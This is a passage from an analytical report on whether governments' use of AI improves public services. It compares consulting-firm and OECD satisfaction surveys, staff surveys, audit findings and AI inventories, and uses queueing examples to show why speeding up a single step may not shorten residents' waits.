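BCG reports no ratings of services from before and after they introduced AI. Its data make a better case for reliability. The best-performing services scored 15 points higher on satisfaction, and Carrasco and colleagues warn governments not to build AI "over a broken service". This warning resembles Accenture's complaint about old procedures, but BCG doesn't say how many governments are building AI this way.

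### Why Accenture's figure rose and BCG's fell

The OECD does not sell AI, but its members are the governments rated in its survey. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) reports that, in 17 countries with data for all three rounds, the share of people satisfied with administrative services rose from 64% in 2021 to 65% in 2023 and 67% in 2025.

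| | Sisto and colleagues (Accenture) | Carrasco and colleagues (BCG) | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 44% to 59%, 2022–2025 | Net 79 to 66, 2016–2026 | 64% to 67%, 2021–2025 |
| What people rated | Their digital experiences with government | Online government services | Quality of administrative services, such as applying for an ID or benefits |
| What counts as satisfied | "Mostly or always good" | Satisfied minus dissatisfied | 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10 |
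| Who answered | Mostly infrequent users in 2022, regular users in 2025 | Regular internet users | The general population |
| Same countries throughout | No | Yes | Yes |

The OECD also asked recent users whether the digital service they had used was easy to use. In 2025, 68% were satisfied on that point, almost the same share as in 2023. Answers to the OECD's question about services in general could hide growing annoyance with government websites if in-person services were improving.

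The choice of respondents probably matters more. In the OECD's data, 68% of people who had used an administrative service in the past year were satisfied, compared with 61% of everyone else. This supports the suspicion that Accenture's switch to surveying regular users raised its figure. BCG's respondents may have changed in the opposite direction. In poorer countries, regular internet users were a fairly young and well-off minority in 2016, but by 2026 they included many people who find online forms difficult. BCG balanced its samples by characteristics such as location and gender, which would not correct for this change.

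The starting years differ too. Both firms could be right if satisfaction fell after 2016, reached a low around 2022 and had recovered by the spring of 2025, when Accenture did its fieldwork. But the OECD's average shows no such dip, and BCG's figures fell again between 2024 and 2026. Both firms used online panels, so the method can't explain the disagreement by itself, but it does make each trend depend on who was on the panel that year.

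For rich countries, the OECD's series deserves the most weight because it compares answers to the same question in the same countries over time. It suggests a slow improvement. Several countries in Accenture's surveys have done better than the average. In France, satisfaction rose from 52% in 2023 to 59% in 2025, according to the OECD (2026), and in Australia and Luxembourg it has risen in every round. In New Zealand, which Accenture did not survey, it rose from 70% to 71% over the same two years, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions*.

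A three-point gain in four years is consistent with the milder form of the experience paradox, in which satisfaction doesn't keep pace with AI, but not with a fall in satisfaction.

### Rising expectations

Carrasco and colleagues offer rising expectations as an explanation for low satisfaction, independent of old procedures. Suppose that in 2016 a woman expects a new passport to take three weeks and is pleased when it arrives in two. In 2026 her bank replaces a lost card in two days, so she expects a passport within three days, but it takes a week. She is less satisfied even though the passport office has become twice as fast.

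If this is happening, the paradox could arise even in a government that used AI perfectly. Redesign would not fix the problem permanently either. A parent who receives child benefit without applying would be delighted the first time but take it for granted with the second child.

There is some evidence for this account. Nearly three-quarters of BCG's respondents expect government websites to work as well as those of companies like Google and Amazon, or of the best banks and airlines. The OECD similarly cautions about its own results that a faster service might only raise expectations and leave the share of people satisfied with its speed unchanged.

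But in BCG's survey, the people who rated online government services above private ones outnumbered those who rated them below by 11 points in 2016 and by 33 points in 2026. If people were less satisfied because companies had pulled ahead, this margin should have shrunk. The share of people with no problems also fell, which suggests that the services themselves got worse in some way, although people with higher standards may also notice more problems. In the OECD's survey, the share of recent users satisfied with the speed of access rose by three points between 2023 and 2025, so rising expectations have not cancelled out every improvement there.

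A weaker version of the account could still be true. People's expectations may come from government itself, for instance when someone renews a licence in two minutes and then has to fill in a 12-page benefit form. Private services may also have become more irritating, leaving people less happy with all websites.

A change in what people do online could have the same effect as rising expectations. Governments tend to put easy transactions online first and harder ones later. Suppose 90% of people who renew a licence online are satisfied, compared with 70% of those who claim a benefit. If renewals make up 80% of online transactions, average satisfaction is 86%. If they make up only half, it is 80%, even though neither service has become worse. A 2024 OECD survey of ten EU members found a larger gap in one country, where 90% of people who had retired were satisfied with the services they used,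 compared with 56% of those who had lost a loved one. Carrasco and colleagues also say that government services have become more complex, with more parts that can break down.

BCG could separate these explanations by asking people how long they expected a particular service to take and how long it took. If waits are shorter but satisfaction is still lower, expectations are the likely reason.

The OECD's data also indicate that residents care about speed. Among recent users, people satisfied with how quickly they could access a service were 11 percentage points more likely to be satisfied overall, after allowing for their views on its other aspects. For ease of access, the figure was 10 points. These are associations, however, and the OECD's model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in satisfaction.

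### Trust in government AI

Accenture found that 47% of residents trust their government to use AI responsibly, which Africanews called a "trust gap". Trust in government is also limited more generally. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that 40% of people in 33 member countries have high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% have little or none. Accenture's average includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, which are not OECD members and may have raised it. Still, the two figures are no reason to think that people trust governments much less with AI than with anything else.

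In 2025, the OECD also added a question on how confident people were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when using AI in the future. Confidence was highest that services would be better tailored to individual needs (43%) and that costs would be lower (42%). Fewer people were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas (37%), that people would be treated fairly (35%), that agencies would be open about their use of AI (34%), or that they would protect personal data (32%). About a third were not confident in any of the six.

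"Responsibly" in Accenture's question presumably covers the last four outcomes more than the first two, and the OECD's figures for those four are 10 to 15 points below Accenture's 47%. How the two organisations counted answers might explain much of the gap. The OECD used a scale from 0 to 10 and counted only 6 and above as confident. On human oversight, 37% were confident, 36% were not, and more than a quarter were in the middle or had no opinion. Excluding that last group, 51% were confident. If Accenture gave its respondents no middle option, that alone would make its figure higher. In another OECD survey, from 2024, 44% were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit claims only when it was safe and trustworthy, which is very close to Accenture's result.

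Many of these answers are probably not firm opinions about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), an academic review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in government overall. In the OECD's data, the strongest predictor of optimism about government AI was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies well. Familiarity with AI also mattered, as about three in ten people who said they could explain it to others were confident of five or six of the outcomes, compared with about one in ten of those least familiar with it.

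BCG asked what would increase people's trust, and the answers bear on Accenture's recommendations. About a third chose public reports on performance, a right of appeal to a human, or independent audits. Fewer chose detailed technical documentation, which is not encouraging for algorithm registers if they read like that. The results were better for proactive services. About 60% were comfortable with AI that works out which services a person qualifies for and acts on their behalf, and 33% were uncomfortable. For AI that decides who gets a service, 52% were comfortable and 41% uncomfortable.

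### What public employees report

Survey estimates of how many public employees use AI vary widely. ITIF puts the share at over 70%, based on the Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants behind its index. ITIF also writes that only 18% think governments use AI effectively, but Public First's wording is "very effectively", which is a stricter standard.

Official surveys show much lower use. New Zealand's Public Service Commission (2025) found that 33% of public servants had ever used AI for work and 14% used it regularly. More than 44,000 people in 40 agencies took part in the survey in March 2025, around the time of Accenture's fieldwork. An academic survey by Oliver Giesecke of Stanford's Hoover Institution similarly found that a quarter of civil servants used generative AI for work tasks and about one in six used it every week.

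The consulting firm KPMG's *Half of public servants turn to AI, raising risks* (2025) also reports low adoption among organisations. It found that only 22% of public sector organisations in Canada, one of Accenture's 14 countries, had adopted AI. Accenture's adoption figure was 70%. Both firms sell advice on AI, so a commercial motive can't explain the difference. They probably meant different things by adoption.

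The British government's annual staff survey covers far more people than any of these. In the autumn of 2025, 343,961 civil servants answered it, or 59% of those eligible. According to the *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), 27% of staff in the median organisation thought AI tools saved them an hour or more a week.

Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reported that the share varied widely between departments. It was 57% at the science and technology department but only 22% at the tax authority and at the department that pays benefits. Residents are therefore least likely to see AI's benefits when dealing with those last two, which have the most contact with the public.

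The other surveys broadly support Accenture on training. New Zealand's Public Service Association, a trade union, surveyed 900 of its members and found that only 12% of those who used AI had been trained in it, according to the NZ Herald. In the UK, the median score for learning and development fell by two points in a year, though that score covers all kinds of training. Apolitical, a learning network for officials, found that 39% named AI training as their top request, but it surveyed its own users and runs courses itself. None of these surveys shows that training leads to better services. Among the main British departments, the tax authority had the largest rise in its learning and development score but the smallest share of staff saving an hour a week.

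The New Zealand union's survey also offers some indirect support for Anglada's claim about old procedures. Among members who used AI, 94% had started on their own initiative, according to the Public Service Association's *Worker Involvement Critical In Developing AI For The Good Of Aotearoa*. KPMG similarly found that half of the Canadian public servants who use AI rely on publicly available tools. When employees adopt AI on their own, it will nearly always speed up an existing step, because an official who opens ChatGPT herself can draft a letter faster but can't abolish the form that made the letter necessary.

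Staff surveys in Australia and the UK give little support to the claim that employees feel less empowered. Accenture surveyed both countries. More than 151,000 Australian public servants, 81% of the workforce, answered their government's 2025 survey. The Australian Public Service Commission's *APS Commissioner message* (2025) reports that scores for engagement, support for innovation and senior leadership all rose from 2024. In the UK, the engagement score rose by one point to 65%, though most other scores slipped. But engagement, which includes pride in the organisation, is not the same as empowerment, and a one-year change doesn't rule out a fall since 2022.

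Frontline staff may also feel differently from the average public servant. At Services Australia, the country's main benefits and payments agency, 89% of staff were happy to "go the extra mile" in 2025 (*APS census report*, 2025), and 87% were in 2026 (*APS census report*, 2026). That two-point drop is much smaller than Accenture's 14 points.

In the British results, engagement fell by three or four points at the science department, the Treasury and the business department, where at least half of staff said AI saved them an hour a week. It rose by three points at the tax authority, where few said so. These figures are not enough to attribute the differences to AI, because other things also changed. The science department's score for clear objectives fell by 12 points in the same year, which suggests some wider upheaval, and satisfaction with pay at the tax authority rose by eight points.

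### What an opinion survey can't detect

Governments can use surveys to find out how people feel about a service, but those feelings and the service itself can change separately. Since 2018, French law has protected people who make an honest mistake on a form, and an agency must prove that they acted deliberately before penalising them. Yet the OECD found that the French are no more likely than people in Ireland or Iceland to expect an official to help them correct a mistake. It suggests that too few people have experienced the new rule. A survey of residents would therefore have missed the reform almost entirely.

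In Japan and Korea, by contrast, people who have recently used an administrative service are at least ten points more likely than others to expect fair treatment from officials and to trust the government. The OECD suspects that public services there have an image problem. A campaign to improve that image could raise satisfaction among people who had not used a service, even if no procedure changed.

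Employees' answers have a similar limit, since an hour saved by one employee may not shorten a resident's wait. The dates in the case files would show whether the wait got shorter. Finding out whether AI changed the steps of the service or only sped one up requires looking at what each system does.

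## What official inventories and audits show governments using AI for

Some governments publish inventories of the AI systems their agencies use, and auditors have checked agencies' progress with AI. These records are a better test of Anglada's claim about old procedures than opinion surveys, because they describe what the software does. Few of their compilers asked whether a system had changed the steps of a service, but British auditors did.

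### Redesign in British government

The most direct evidence comes from the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament, surveyed 89 government bodies in autumn 2023 and got answers from 87. It asked the 32 bodies that had AI fully in use what they expected to achieve with it, and they could choose several answers. Twenty-eight expected better quality in existing services, 22 expected greater efficiency, and 20 expected greater speed. Twelve expected to develop new services, and only five expected a substantial redesign.

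This supports Anglada, and it partly supports those who turned his "often" into "most". Of the 32 bodies, 27 had no AI system in use that they expected to redesign a service substantially. But 12 bodies were developing new services, which also goes beyond doing an old step faster. Depending on how many of the other five were among these 12, between 12 and 17 of the 32 bodies (at most just over half) had at least one system with a more ambitious aim than improving what already existed.

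"Substantial" is also a high threshold. An agency that used AI to drop one document from an application would probably not have chosen that option, even though it had removed a step. And the bodies were describing their hopes rather than measured results.

Of the 61 bodies piloting or planning AI, 22 (36%) aimed for a substantial redesign, compared with 16% of those with AI in use. The National Audit Office suggests that bodies may see more opportunity for transformation ahead. But much of the difference could arise because a body was counted if even one of its systems was meant to achieve this, and bodies typically had one or two systems in use but a median of four in pilots or plans. If one in 12 systems were meant to achieve a substantial redesign, a body with two systems would have a 16% chance of having at least one of that kind, and a body with four would have a 29% chance.

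Twenty-one of 32 bodies told the office they used AI to support operational decisions, such as which cases to prioritise or who is eligible, making this the most common purpose. Nineteen used AI for internal processes and 19 for research or monitoring. Only six used it to provide a service or deal with the public directly. Most British residents therefore could not have noticed AI in government at the time, except perhaps when using the tax authority's online assistant.

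These findings cover one country three years ago, when the 87 bodies had only 74 AI systems in use between them. No other official source found for this report covers redesign so directly, so the report relies heavily on this finding despite the small numbers.

### The OECD's 200 cases

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025) covers many more countries and draws on 200 uses of AI in 11 areas of government, from tax collection to the courts. OECD staff found these cases through desk research, meetings with officials and the organisation's own data collections. The cases are not a random sample, and in the chapter that analyses them, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, the OECD warns that its findings do not generalise to all government AI.

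The largest group, 57% of the cases according to eolas Magazine, aims to automate, streamline or tailor services. For testing Anglada's claim, that category is too broad, because it would include both a chatbot that explains the child benefit form and a system that makes the form unnecessary. The OECD also gives narrower aims, and a case can have more than one:

| Aim | Share of the 200 cases |
|---|---|
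| Make analytical work more productive | 31% |
| Detect improper transactions and integrity risks | 25% |
| Support decisions and make sense of current conditions | 18% |
| Tailor services to personal needs | 15% |
| Forecast future conditions | 15% |
| Make information easier to manage and find | 12% |
| Automate mundane tasks | 9% |
| Help outsiders engage with government and hold it to account | 5% |
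| Open up opportunities for citizens, civil society and businesses | 4% |

The 9% for mundane tasks is surprisingly low if governments mainly use AI to get through old paperwork faster, and the OECD remarks that it goes against conventional expectations. But AI that makes analysis more productive often speeds up existing work too. For example, a chatbot in North Carolina answers government staff's questions about purchasing rules without changing the rules or the purchasing steps. Together the two aims cover at most 40% of the cases, which falls short of "most", though some of the forecasting and fraud systems surely speed up existing work as well.

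The OECD concludes that AI is most common in services for the public, but only six of the 32 British bodies used it that way. The OECD's method of finding cases probably favours new uses, because officials at an international meeting are more likely to mention a new public chatbot than a back-office tool that compares two documents. Officials also told the OECD that established uses of AI have become so ordinary that agencies may no longer think to report them, so some older systems may be missing.

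The OECD's Digital Government Outlook, published in June 2026, uses a questionnaire instead. It covers 36 member countries and eight candidates for membership; the US and Germany did not take part. In the chapter on AI, the OECD reports that 86% of members used it in internal processes by 2025, up from 70% in 2023. The share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%. About a third used it in policymaking, and a third in oversight. These figures count countries, so a government with one chatbot can count as much as one with hundreds of systems.

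The answers about generative AI better fit the picture of governments using AI to speed up work. Governments in 20 of the 36 countries use it to support their staff, for instance with drafting and searching. Thirteen use it to design or deliver public services, mostly for early ideas, user research and prototypes.

The OECD also shares Accenture's view of government services. Its *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026) describes them as "too reactive and fragmented" to reach people simply and proactively. This independently supports the idea that proactive services are rare, but it doesn't establish what governments are using AI for now.

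### The American inventory and what it leaves out

US law requires federal agencies to report how they use AI. The White House's budget office (OMB) published the latest inventory on 14 April 2026. It has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, more than twice the previous year's 1,757, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of the entries (1,818), according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

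The growth is partly due to changes in reporting. When FedScoop asked the researcher Valerie Wirtschafter whether agencies were using more AI or just reporting it better, she answered, "probably both and also NASA". NASA's entries rose from about 18 to 425, which accounts for 22% of the total increase.

Common types of AI use include text identification, pattern recognition, summarisation, prediction and chatbots. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* groups the entries by field instead, and finds, for example, that 54% of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement and 45% of the Department of Veterans Affairs' uses support health care. Neither grouping distinguishes uses that speed up an existing process from those that redesign it. For example, software that summarises a veteran's medical file would be classed as summarisation and as health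 care whether it saved a doctor ten minutes before an examination or let the department approve a claim without one.

The inventory also leaves out many of the tools most relevant to Anglada's claim. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to report common commercial products only in consolidated form, because listing every instance would be impracticable. An office assistant that drafts emails is one such product, so the individual entries probably understate how much of the government's AI only speeds up existing steps. The Defense Department is exempt from this reporting.

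Agencies don't always complete the entries properly. In an earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies' inventories, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that 15 agencies add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. Even a complete entry is the agency's own description of its system, and an agency that has just paid for a product to process a form faster has little reason to say the form is unnecessary.

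Algorithm registers vary just as much, and their length mostly reflects how diligently agencies fill them in. The OECD reports that only six of its member countries have a public register. The Dutch one lists more than 1,300 algorithms, and the British one has 131 records. Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people, has documented almost 170 public-sector AI uses in its central repository. Britain surely doesn't use less AI than Estonia. Its government announced in February 2024 that departments would have to publish records, but a parliamentary committee complained that they had published only a handful by January 2025.

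Few governments could add results to their inventories. Only 10 of the 36 OECD members report having studied the impact of any AI use in government, and such a study may be a forecast made before the system went live. Half of the 36 still say they base adoption decisions on evidence of potential savings or efficiency.

### Sorting individual systems

The official categories don't separate systems that speed up a service from those that redesign it, so each system has to be classified individually. Under the definition of redesign, a system that removes no step and changes neither who starts the service nor who decides only speeds up the existing service. A step still counts if software does it instead of a person, because the service still depends on it.

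The table applies the rule to six systems that the National Audit Office and the OECD describe. The descriptions come from an audit report and two case collections, not from full register entries.

| System | Removes a step? | Changes who starts? | Changes who decides? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM Land Registry (UK): finds differences between application forms and other documents | No | No | No | Speeding up |
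| HM Revenue & Customs (UK): online assistant for taxpayers | No | No | No | Speeding up |
| Tax courts (Brazil): groups similar appeals and gives them to the same officers | No | No | No | Speeding up |
| BÄR (Sweden): predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work | Unclear | No | Unclear | Uncertain |
| Alice (Brazil): scans public purchasing for signs of fraud and error | No | Yes | No | Redesign, but of audits |
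| Living England (UK): maps habitats from satellite images and field records | – | – | – | Neither |

The Land Registry's tool is the clearest case. It finds discrepancies that caseworkers used to look for themselves, but people still send in the same forms and a caseworker still handles the application. There would be fewer discrepancies to find if the registry could fill in the forms from its own records.

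The Swedish system is much harder to classify. The employment service uses it to guide decisions about which support a jobseeker gets, so officially staff still decide. If they depart from its prediction in a third of cases, they also decide in practice, but if they do so in only one case out of a hundred, the software has in effect taken over the decision. The agency's case files could show how often staff depart from the prediction, which can't be determined from a short description of the system.

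Alice counts as redesign under this rule. It checks purchases continuously and prompts auditors to act, so an audit can start without anyone complaining about the contract or selecting it for review. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits. This may well save public money, but someone renewing a passport would not notice it. Redesign of this kind could therefore become common without affecting the satisfaction figures.

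Living England is a habitat map that helps officials make environmental policy. Without AI, they would have to survey the whole country or do without the detail. The map is neither a faster procedure nor a redesigned service, because nobody applies for it. Dividing all government AI into those two groups therefore misclassifies systems used for research or monitoring. About 60% of the British bodies with AI in use had at least one such system.

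A single system can also belong to both groups. One British body was piloting or planning software that recommends whether a case needs checks by a third party. Applicants whose cases need none would skip a step, while everyone else would go through the same process as before. Several of the planned systems would only speed up the existing process. The agency would keep its forms and automate copying their text into case management software.

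Six systems chosen for their variety can't show what proportion of government AI is used to speed up work. Researchers could estimate that by drawing a few hundred entries at random from a large register such as the Dutch one, having two people sort each entry independently, and asking the agency about any disagreements.

### Adoption from 7% to 97%

Accenture's claim also depends on AI adoption being high, and its 70% is far above most official counts. The British audit shows how much the definition matters, because the same 87 bodies can produce almost any figure:

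| What counts as adopting AI | Bodies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system fully in use that deals with the public | 6 | 7% |
| At least one system of any kind fully in use | 32 | 37% |
| The same, or at least a pilot | 54 | 62% |
| The same, or at least planning under way | 64 | 74% |
| The same, or exploring opportunities | 84 | 97% |

An organisation could count towards the 37% while making little use of AI. A tax office with 5,000 employees could qualify by buying 50 licences for an AI tool and putting them into regular use, even if the other 99% of its staff had nothing new. On the other hand, the National Audit Office excluded simple rules-based automation, AI that comes built into office software by default, and employees' own use of public chatbots, all of which a survey of employees might include.

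Accenture itself used the 37% figure in *Building a smarter state* (March 2026), where Ashish Goel, its head of public service in the UK and Ireland, wrote that 37% of government bodies had deployed AI, "with a further 61% piloting solutions". He gave no source or date. The first number matches the audit office's survey, which was more than two years old by then. The second appears to be a mistake. In that survey, another 37% were piloting or planning AI but had none in use. The audit report uses the phrase "a further 61%" for bodies that planned to write an AI strategy, and it also counted 61 bodies with AI pilots or plans. Goel's figures leave only 2% of bodies neither using nor piloting AI, whereas the auditors found that 26% were not using, piloting or planning it.

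The 37% figure doesn't refute Accenture's 70%, because adoption has probably risen a good deal since 2023 and the 70% is an index compiled from employees' answers in 14 countries. But showing that governments adopted AI and got little for it requires counting systems in regular use, and the official figures for those are lower.

Other consulting firms' figures vary in the same way. Capgemini found that 64% of public organisations were using, piloting or "exploring" generative AI, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK leads in European government AI adoption* (2025). In EY's *How can the transformative power of data and AI*, 26% of organisations had deployed AI in part or all of their operations, and 12% had deployed generative AI. ITIF publicised a figure of over 70%, which is similar to Accenture's but is a share of individual public servants, not agencies.

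The lowest figure is 6%, the share of US state technology chiefs (three of 48) who told NASCIO and Accenture that their state had scaled up generative AI in citizen services. "Scaled" there means that teams have built AI into their work, measure how it performs and keep improving it. Another 15 said their state had a strategy and a documented list of opportunities, and 24 reported only pilots or isolated uses. Counting all three groups as adopters would put adoption at 88%.

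The OECD (2025) reports that many government AI projects stay in the pilot phase, so part of the experience paradox may come from counting pilots as adoption.

### What holds agencies back

Auditors and officials mostly name the same obstacles: old software, poor data, a shortage of skills and unsuitable funding. The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) puts old software and poor data at the top of its findings. Futurescot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges* reports that an estimated 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024, and that about a third of the 72 riskiest still had no money for repairs. Computer Weekly's *Public Accounts Committee calls out legacy IT* reports that the science and technology department told the committee government data is often of poor quality and hard to get out of legacy systems.

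The British evidence suggests that legacy systems more often prevent agencies from using AI than get automated, which is at odds with the complaint in Africanews about "automating legacy systems". Legacy systems probably also influence which kind of AI agencies adopt. An agency can put a chatbot on its website without changing the old database behind it, but to pay child benefit from the birth register, it has to connect that database to another one. Old software may therefore be one reason agencies speed up old steps instead of redesigning them, in addition to their other reasons for keeping those steps.

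A lack of skills is the most common obstacle in the OECD's work, and 70% of the British bodies had trouble recruiting or keeping people with AI skills. In October 2022 the British government had over 4,000 vacancies in digital and data jobs, and its pay was too low to attract enough people to fill them. Training has begun to catch up, but much of it is general. In the OECD's questionnaire, 32 of 36 countries had some AI training for public servants, but only 13 taught them how to use AI in public services, which fits Accenture's November explanation.

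Governments can fund the start of an AI project more easily than its later stages. Governments in 32 of the 36 countries fund AI in some form, but 17 of them do so from general digital budgets, and the OECD considers public investment and procurement too rigid for projects that develop step by step. An agency may get money for a pilot one year and have to compete for funds again the next, before it has results. NASCIO and Accenture warn US states that they risk "pilot paralysis" without lasting funds. This problem hinders efforts to redesign government work more than efforts to speed it up, because connecting two agencies' records can easily take longer than a budget year, while a licence for a drafting tool is quick to buy.

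These explanations come partly from the agencies themselves, and it is easier to blame old computers or a tight budget than a badly run project. But the British auditors also concluded that large benefits from AI would probably require "significant changes in business processes". That is close to Accenture's argument, and the audit office, unlike Accenture, does not sell AI services.

In 2023, British government analysts estimated AI's benefits by looking at the tasks that civil servants do now. They concluded that AI could automate almost a third of them, but didn't examine whether this was feasible or what it would cost. By July 2026, the government expected digital technology and AI to save £45 billion a year, according to Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*. Estimating benefits task by task means assuming that every existing task is worth doing.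 Software that processes an unnecessary form in half the time counts as a saving, even though abolishing the form would save more.

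## Why a faster step may not make a better service

Even if governments mostly use AI to speed up old procedures, that might not be why residents see little benefit. Accenture's explanation is right only if faster work inside an office fails to help residents. This can easily happen, because an official's work often takes up only a tiny part of the time a resident waits.

### Work and waiting

Suppose a resident waits 30 days for a building permit, and officials spend two hours of that time working on it. The two hours are the handling time, and the 30 days are the elapsed time. If AI halves the handling time, the office saves an hour on every permit, which adds up over a year. But the resident's wait falls by only one hour out of 720, because for the rest of the month the file sits in someone's inbox or moves between the planning office and the fire department.

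Some real cases are more extreme. One insurer, cited in Hammer's *Reengineering Work* (1990), estimated that an application took 22 days to process but that staff worked on it for just 17 minutes. If the waiting stayed the same, software that did all the work instantly would have saved the customer 17 minutes.

But the waiting time may change. Some waits are fixed, such as when a committee meets once a month or neighbours have three weeks to object, and faster software does not shorten these. Other files wait only because the official is busy with the files ahead of them, and then saving a little time on each file can shorten the wait a lot.

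### When a small saving goes a long way

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one official and one queue. Capacity is the number of cases the official can finish in an hour of steady work, and arrivals are the number that come in per hour. The average time a case spends in the system, in hours, includes both the wait and the work:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

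If an official can handle 10 cases an hour and 9 arrive, the average time per case is 1/(10 − 9), or one hour, made up of six minutes of work and 54 minutes of waiting. If AI makes the step 10% faster, capacity rises to 11 cases an hour and the average falls to 1/(11 − 9), or half an hour. The applicant saves an average of 30 minutes, although the official spends only about 33 seconds less on each case.

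The effect is so large because the official was busy 90% of the time. A queue builds up whenever several cases come in together, and an official who can handle two more cases an hour than usually arrive clears it about twice as fast as an official who can handle only one more. In a quieter office with five arrivals an hour, the same improvement would cut the average time only from 12 minutes to 10.

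The gain is also easy to lose. If the agency makes it easier to apply and arrivals rise to 10, the average goes back to one hour. More people get the service, perhaps including parents who had never heard of child benefit, but those who were already applying notice no improvement. The average also goes back to one hour if the agency cuts staff time by 9% to save money, because capacity then returns to 10. A government that counts on AI to reduce spending, as the British one does, can't use the same saved hour to shorten the queue.

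The formula holds only under fairly strict conditions. Cases must arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and handling times must also vary at random, with many short cases and a few long ones. The official must take cases in order and be able to handle them faster than they arrive on average, and nobody can give up waiting. A real tax office doesn't meet all these conditions, because cases surge before the filing deadline and staff go on holiday in August.

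Agencies with growing backlogs do not meet the last condition. If 10.5 cases arrive an hour and the office can handle 10, the backlog grows by 20 cases in a 40-hour week, and there is no stable average. Raising capacity to 11 cases an hour would shrink the backlog by 20 cases a week, so a backlog of 1,000 would take 50 weeks to clear. Residents surveyed during that time might well report that nothing had improved.

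Most services also have more than one step. Suppose one official can draft 12 decisions an hour and another can approve 10. If 9 cases arrive each hour, a case spends an average of 20 minutes at the drafting stage and 60 at approval, or 80 in total. If AI doubles the speed of drafting, the total falls to 64 minutes. If it makes approval 10% faster instead, the total falls to 50. Agencies may still be tempted to use AI for drafting, because approval carries legal responsibility and chatbots are known for drafting.

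Greg Ulrich, a Mastercard executive, described a related problem at an event covered in *'Close to zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said that speeding up one step in an 80-step process just creates a backlog at the next. This is true if the faster step had been holding cases back. In the drafting example it had not been, so the approving official receives nine cases an hour either way.

Speeding up a step therefore helps residents when that step is the bottleneck, demand stays the same and the agency keeps its staff. Accenture's claim is too strong if it means that speeding up an old procedure can't improve a service.

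### Errors that come back

A tool can also reduce the average work per case and still make the queue longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how this could happen in software development, where AI produces a quick draft, a human reviewer misses some errors, and the faulty work comes back later. Most tasks become shorter but a few become very long, and everyone behind a long task has to wait.

The effect can be large. Suppose every case takes exactly six minutes and nine arrive an hour at random. The standard formula for one official and handling times of any pattern is:

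average wait = arrivals × average of the squared handling times / (2 × share of time the official is free)

In minutes, that is 0.15 × 36 / (2 × 0.1), or 27 minutes of waiting, plus six minutes of work, for a total of 33. This is less than the hour above because no case is unusually long. If AI cuts 97 cases out of 100 to three minutes, but an error makes each of the other three take 75 minutes, the average handling time falls from six minutes to just over five. The average time in the system nearly doubles, to 64 minutes.

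These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the error rate. If only one case in 100 came back, the average time in the system would fall to about 15 minutes. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, this objection to speeding up weakens.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions for someone rather than only answering questions, could weaken the argument about waiting too. If an agent did all the staff work on a permit, the file would no longer wait for one busy official after another. This would still be a speedup, and the fixed waits would remain, but the applicant might get an answer in days.

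### Where the argument for redesign comes from

Anglada's complaint dates back to at least 1990, when Michael Hammer, who ran a consulting firm, wrote that companies "leave the existing processes intact and use computers simply to speed them up". He blamed this for the disappointing returns on their computers.

His best example was Ford's department for paying suppliers. It employed more than 500 people in North America, and managers hoped new computers would let them cut about 20% of the jobs. Clerks compared three documents (the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice) and spent most of their time on cases where these disagreed. Ford asked suppliers to stop sending invoices, rather than giving clerks better software to investigate the mismatches. A worker at the loading dock then checked each delivery against the order in a database, and the computer prepared the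 payment. Hammer reports that this cut staff by 75% where Ford introduced it.

Paying a benefit directly from the birth register would follow the same logic, because the claim form, like the invoice, mostly repeats information the organisation already has. But Hammer chose examples from companies where redesign had worked, and he sold advice on how to do it. He admitted that redesign was an "all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result".

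Loch (1998), in *Operations Management and Reengineering*, tested part of Hammer's approach with a computer simulation. Each case needed four tasks, averaging 4.8 hours of work in total. One case in ten had a complication, and those cases accounted for a quarter of all the work. Loch kept the work the same and changed who did it and in what order.

| Arrangement | Average time per case |
|---|---|
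| Four specialists in a row, first come, first served | 110.6 hours |
| The same, but difficult tasks have lower priority | 49.2 hours |
| Generalists, with a specialist for difficult cases | 17.8 hours |
| Generalists who each do all four tasks, for any case | 13.1 hours |
| The same, but difficult tasks have lower priority | 5.2 hours |

The results partly support Hammer, because ending the handovers between specialists cut the average time by 88% without making any task faster. But simply changing the order of work cut it by more than half, with no new computer system or retraining. This is neither speeding up nor redesign in the sense used here, because each step stays the same and takes as long as before. An agency choosing between a chatbot and a complete overhaul may be overlooking a cheaper option.

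The simulation leaves out the drawbacks of each arrangement. Generalists need more training and probably higher pay, and Loch notes that combining jobs brings little benefit when cases are all alike. Giving difficult tasks lower priority makes people with complicated lives wait longest, which a public agency may find hard to defend.

### Factories and electric motors

In 1990, the same year as Hammer's essay, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. His comparison suggests that a new technology may bring little benefit until people reorganise their work around it.

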